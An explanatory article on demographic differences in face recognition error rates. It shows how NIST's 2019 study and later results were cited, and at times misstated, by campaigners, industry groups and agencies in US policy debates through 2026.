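To separate skin tone from race, they looked only at mugshots of Black men. They compared pairs of different men whose similarity scores were high enough to cause false matches with pairs whose scores were average. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more men with very dark skin. Three people rated the skin tone in each photograph on a six-point scale, and the ratings were nearly the same for both sets. A repeat with colour-corrected photographs, six raters and automated measurements gave the same result.

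The experiments are evidence against skin tone being the main reason for the higher false match rates of Black Americans. But they did not include women, and hardly any of the men had skin tone ratings in the two lightest categories, so they provide little evidence about the difference between light and dark skin.

Skin tone may still affect false negatives. The Homeland Security study that Buolamwini cited to Congress found that photographs of the same person received lower similarity scores when that person had darker skin, and that the effect depended on the camera. Measuring skin tone from photographs is difficult. Before colour correction, an automated system put most of one Black man's 150 mugshots in the three lightest categories, which supports NIST's decision not to rely on such estimates.

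The same research group also looked for the causes of the gap between women and men. Training an algorithm on equal numbers of women and men did not close the gap. Hairstyles mattered, because women's hair more often covers part of the face. When the researchers selected and masked photographs so that women and men had about the same area of face showing, Black and white women had no more false non-matches than men.

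Women still had more false matches. The researchers explained this by saying that two different women look more alike than two different men. But they measured similarity with ArcFace's own representation of the faces, so the result may only show that ArcFace is worse at telling women apart.

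## How the two were used in policy debate, December 2019 to 2026

Within weeks of the NIST study's publication, campaigners and the face recognition industry were both quoting it in their favour. Campaigners cited its finding that most algorithms made more errors on some groups than on others, while the industry focused on the best few algorithms.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*, Buolamwini told the Associated Press that the study was a "comprehensive rebuttal" to researchers and vendors who claimed that bias was not an issue or that they had overcome it. She was right that bias was still an issue, since most of the algorithms had unequal error rates. But "comprehensive" was an overstatement, because NIST could not detect a difference in false positives for a few identification algorithms. Craig Watson, who led NIST's Image Group,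 warned against generalising the results "across all the technology".

### The claim of "100 times"

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, wanted a global moratorium on face surveillance. The day after the NIST study came out, EPIC wrote in *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) that false positives were "up to 100 times more likely" for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

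The figure came from NIST's press release, but NIST had given a range of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm, and only for one-to-one matching. EPIC dropped the lower figure and did not mention that some algorithms had no such gap. It then quoted NIST's warning about false accusations, which concerned database searches. A reader could easily conclude that the software was up to 100 times as likely to get a Black person falsely accused, which NIST had not measured.

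The press release had itself simplified the results. The factors near 100 came largely from portraits labelled by country of birth. In the mugshots, which were labelled by race, the factor for Black and Asian women compared with white men was typically about ten.

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, called for regulation in a press release, *NIST issues undeniable scientific documentation of demographic effects in face recognition systems* (2019). It published the release on the same day as the study, before reviewing the study thoroughly. The group proposed that NIST test every biometric product for accuracy and demographic effects before real-world use, and that a government body then approve it for sale. The group gave no error rates, but its main factual claim, that most of the algorithms had demographic differentials, was correct.

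### The claim of "undetectable" differences

The industry's most detailed reply came in early 2020 from Jake Parker, who handled government relations for the Security Industry Association, a trade body. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, he listed as a key takeaway that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between demographic groups.

Further down, he wrote more precisely that NIST had named six suppliers of identification algorithms with undetectable differences in false positive rates. His takeaway left out that this finding covered only one task and one type of error. The finding also came from a single FBI collection of 1.6 million American mugshots, so it may not hold for people from other parts of the world.

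Parker did draw one sound conclusion, that the gap is not inherent in the technology if some developers can avoid it. NIST had reached much the same view after seeing some Chinese developers' results.

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made a similar case in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), which described the differences for the best algorithms as "vanishingly small". But this did not address complaints about the other algorithms. Parker argued that companies were less likely to sell the weaker ones, many of which were at an early stage of development. That is plausible, but apart from a few large federal programmes, he gave no evidence of which algorithms American agencies and shops were using.

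US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs one of those programmes, which matches air travellers to their passport and visa photographs. In HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*, the agency said it used an algorithm from NEC, one of the companies that did well in NIST's test, and that its own data showed "virtually no measurable differential performance" between groups.

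CBP's data probably could not have revealed the problem NIST found. Nearly everyone who boards a flight is a genuine passenger, so the system has few chances to mistake an impostor for someone on the passenger list. Its records therefore mostly show false negatives, whereas the large demographic gaps in NIST's study were in false positives. CBP also named the algorithm's developer but not the version, and versions differ in performance.

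### Small error rates and large databases

Parker's main answer to the "100 times" figure was that a large multiple of a tiny number is still tiny. His example was an algorithm that falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but its false match rate for Black women was only 0.1%. Of 116 algorithms NIST had tested on mugshots, only four had a false match rate above 1% for any group.

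NIST later replied to this argument. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, it recalled that one reaction to the 2019 study had been "So what?". Its answer was that many systems search a database by making a separate comparison with every person in it, so small error rates add up:

- chance that a search returns at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^(number of people in the database)

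At Parker's rate of 0.1%, a search that compares a Black woman who is not in the database with 1,000 other Black women has a 63% chance of returning at least one false match. For a white man compared with 1,000 other white men, the chance is about 10%. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false matches, but the search will then miss more true ones.

The make-up of the database matters too. NIST imagined one with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm that makes 1 false match in 100,000 comparisons of women and 1 in 10 million comparisons of men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in it, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will get a false match, even though women make up only a fifth of the database. (Some algorithms do not search by separate comparisons, and their false positive rates stay roughly constant as the database grows.)

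NIST's real-life example was Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using facial surveillance for five years and reported that the company's system had produced thousands of false positives.

The same arithmetic supports part of the industry's case, because a small database limits false positives for every group. Parker pointed out that many databases are small, such as a list of the 250 passengers on a flight, and CBP made the same argument.

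### How each side used the audits

Parker quoted NIST's criticism of the two audits at length. He correctly wrote that their best-known figure, an error rate of nearly 35% for darker-skinned women, had been big news about face recognition "even though it did not even assess this technology".

But he then made the same mistake. He wrote that, "in contrast" to the 35%, NIST had found that the error rates of verification algorithms were generally below 1%. These were almost certainly false negative rates, since NIST had set its thresholds to keep false match rates far below 1%. So right after explaining that the audits had not tested recognition, he compared their rate of wrong gender labels with the rate of failures to recognise a person. The comparison also left out false positives.

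In a 2020 interview with Biometric Update, Grother said reporters often began by telling him that face recognition was biased. He and his colleagues had included passages in the study to guide the press and academics.

Some campaigners relied mainly on the NIST study and mentioned earlier research only in passing. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts used the study to argue for a state moratorium, which Buolamwini had supported in testimony in October 2019. On the group's blog, Privacy SOS, Lauren Chambers explained both types of error and distinguished verification from identification. But she wrote that face recognition algorithms "across the board" were not ready for use, and did not mention the algorithms without detectable differences. She also wrote that false negative rates showed bias against non-European faces, although Black people had the lowest false negative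 rates in the mugshots.

Chambers noted that Amazon had not submitted its software to NIST, and wrote that existing research on the software's demographic bias suggested the results "might not be pretty". She did not name the research. If she meant *Actionable Auditing*, she was using a gender classifier's errors to predict how well recognition software would perform, an inference NIST had objected to.

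Chambers also expected the gaps to be wider with the poor photographs that police often use. Other critics later made a similar complaint that NIST's test images were too ideal. NIST answered that poor photographs can make the gaps in false positives larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm. The border pictures in the 2019 study suggest that Chambers was more likely to be right about false negatives.

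Amazon's absence also came up at a House hearing in early 2020, where Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that the company had "refused to submit" its algorithm (excerpted by the podcast Congressional Dish, 2020). Amazon claimed that it could not adapt the software to NIST's test. Whittaker argued that, whatever the reason, companies could choose what to reveal.

NIST can test only what developers send it. Audits like Buolamwini's have the real advantage of not needing the company's cooperation, so she and Raji could test Amazon's product without Amazon's help, though they tested only its gender classifier.

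Charles Romine of NIST testified at the same hearing. In June 2019 he had been unsure which type of error his accuracy figure measured, but this time he distinguished false positives from false negatives. Jim Jordan, the senior Republican, hoped for a bipartisan bill. He wanted agencies to tell Congress how they were using the technology and not to expand its use in the meantime. In the excerpts, he did not base these requests on error rates.

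### Human review and mistaken arrests

Parker argued that trained staff check the software's results before anyone acts on them. He suggested this might explain why more than a decade of police use had produced no example of face recognition contributing to a mistaken arrest.

That was already untrue when he wrote it, though he may have had no way of knowing. Buolamwini (2024), in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, named three people whom police arrested between 2019 and 2023 after face recognition misidentified them. Michael Oliver lost his job. Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters, and Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant.

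Human review is a weaker safeguard than Parker implied. Grother (2026) said in *Face Recognition*, a June talk, that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or looking at a demographic group that is new to them.

The arrests are evidence that a false match can do serious harm. They do not show how much of that harm came from demographic differences in the software, because even a system with equal error rates would make some false matches.

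### Buolamwini's testimony in 2024

Buolamwini described the three arrests in her written testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights in March 2024. Her main concern was the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which was testing face recognition at airport checkpoints and had published only an overall accuracy figure.

She used the first audit, Gender Shades, and NIST's data to argue that such averages hide differences between groups. She cited the Gender Shades finding that Microsoft's product was 93.7% accurate overall but 20.8 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. She did not mention Microsoft's much better result in the second audit. The old result still illustrates her point about averages, but it does not show how well the product worked in 2024.

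She then turned to verification, which she called "a different task", and cited NIST's current results instead of the 2019 study. The algorithm at the top of NIST's list had a false match rate of 1.89% for West African women aged 65 and over, more than 3,000 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. An algorithm lower on the list did much better on West African women, so the most accurate algorithm was not the fairest. These results are a good reply to people who had defended face recognition by pointing to the best algorithms.

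Her 3,000 and the 100 of 2019 do not show that the gap grew thirtyfold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the ratio compares the best and worst of 50 groups, made up of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Dividing people into more groups is likely to push the extremes further apart.

If a checkpoint only compares an honest traveller with the photograph on their own identity card, the main risk to them is a false negative rather than a false positive, because a false negative would delay them. Buolamwini gave no false negative rates.

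Although she kept the two tasks apart in her evidence, she wanted laws to cover both. She argued for a broad definition of "facial recognition technologies" that included gender classification and other ways of extracting information from a face. Otherwise, she warned, companies and agencies could use gaps in the law to profile people. Her example was an allegation that IBM had worked with New York police on searching for suspects by skin tone. A broad definition makes sense in a law, but it makes evidence about one task easier to confuse with evidence about another.

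In 2019 Buolamwini asked Congress to make NIST report results for combinations of groups. Five years later she cited NIST as a model and asked other agencies to name the algorithms they used and publish results "in the manner that NIST publicly shares". She also wanted them to include skin colour in those results, which NIST does not do, and to let an independent auditor check the TSA's data.

She thought even flawless face recognition would be dangerous, because it would make surveillance more powerful. She also worried about consent. The AJL had asked travellers to report their experiences, and over 90% of those who replied said they had received no notice of face recognition at the airport. People with a complaint were probably more likely to reply, so we can't infer from this figure how common the problem was among all travellers.

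### NIST's results since 2019

Face recognition has become much more accurate. In his 2026 talk, Grother showed two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. He had also put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with photos of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it first when he searched with later pictures, including one in full profile.

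Grother said that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the database contains a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the search picture is genuine and reasonably good. His remaining caveats included demographics, twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks. The Lennon and Grother examples show how good the software has become at finding someone who is in the database, but they give little information about how often it picks out a stranger when the right person is missing.

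The leading developers are also now closer together in accuracy. Singal reported in August that the gaps between developers were narrowing in database searches (*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). A day later, Singal described the same trend in verification and named demographics as one of the areas in which developers were now competing (*NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). The gaps between demographic groups have lasted longer, and in September Singal called them "persistent" (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

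NIST's own summary is close to its 2019 summary. False positives still vary much more between groups than false negatives do, and are still generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. NIST notes exceptions and says that some developers have dealt with the problem since 2019.

Algorithms differ greatly in how much their false positive rates vary between demographic groups. NIST searched a database of border photographs for people who were not in it. One algorithm returned a false positive about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

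Part of the factor of 200 came from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. With over three times as many possible wrong matches, East Asian women would have had more false positives even if the algorithm had treated both groups alike. After adjusting for this, the factor is still about 60 per comparison.

NIST now also sums up each algorithm's inequality in two numbers, which an international standard from 2024 requires:

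- **Maximum over geometric mean:** the error rate of the worst-served group divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have 1, 1, 10 and 100 false matches per million comparisons, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 10 × 100, or about 5.6, and the result is about 18.
- **Gini coefficient:** a measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate, and gets closer to 1 as the errors fall more on a few groups.

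These numbers make it easier for a buyer to compare algorithms, but they measure only how much error rates differ between groups. An algorithm that was equally inaccurate for every group would get a perfect score on both, so the buyer also needs to look at the error rates themselves.

In 2019 NIST said that it had not explored the causes of demographic differences. In its 2025 slides, it says that false positive rates vary because developers do not train algorithms on diverse data or train them to equalise the rates, but it includes no experiment that shows this. NIST advises buyers to avoid algorithms with large differences, or to choose a threshold that keeps false positives acceptable for the worst-served group.

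The slides still criticise the news coverage that followed Gender Shades for confusing face analysis with face recognition and for failing to distinguish false positives from false negatives.

### Immigration enforcement and Mobile Fortify

By late 2025 the debate had extended to Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration agents use. Biometric Update reported that Senator Edward Markey and three other senators had demanded that Immigration and Customs Enforcement stop using it, amid growing concern about privacy.

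CBP's defence of its airport system does not easily apply to such an app. At a boarding gate, the system can search a short list of passengers, but an agent who stops a stranger has no such list and may have to search a much larger database. The person stopped may also have no easy way to correct a mistake, whereas an air traveller can show a passport.

The older figures are a poor guide to how often the app makes mistakes. The 35% from Gender Shades measures errors in labeling gender, and "100 times" is a ratio between groups, not an error rate. Better evidence would be NIST's latest false positive results for the version of the algorithm that agents use, along with the threshold and the database's size and make-up.
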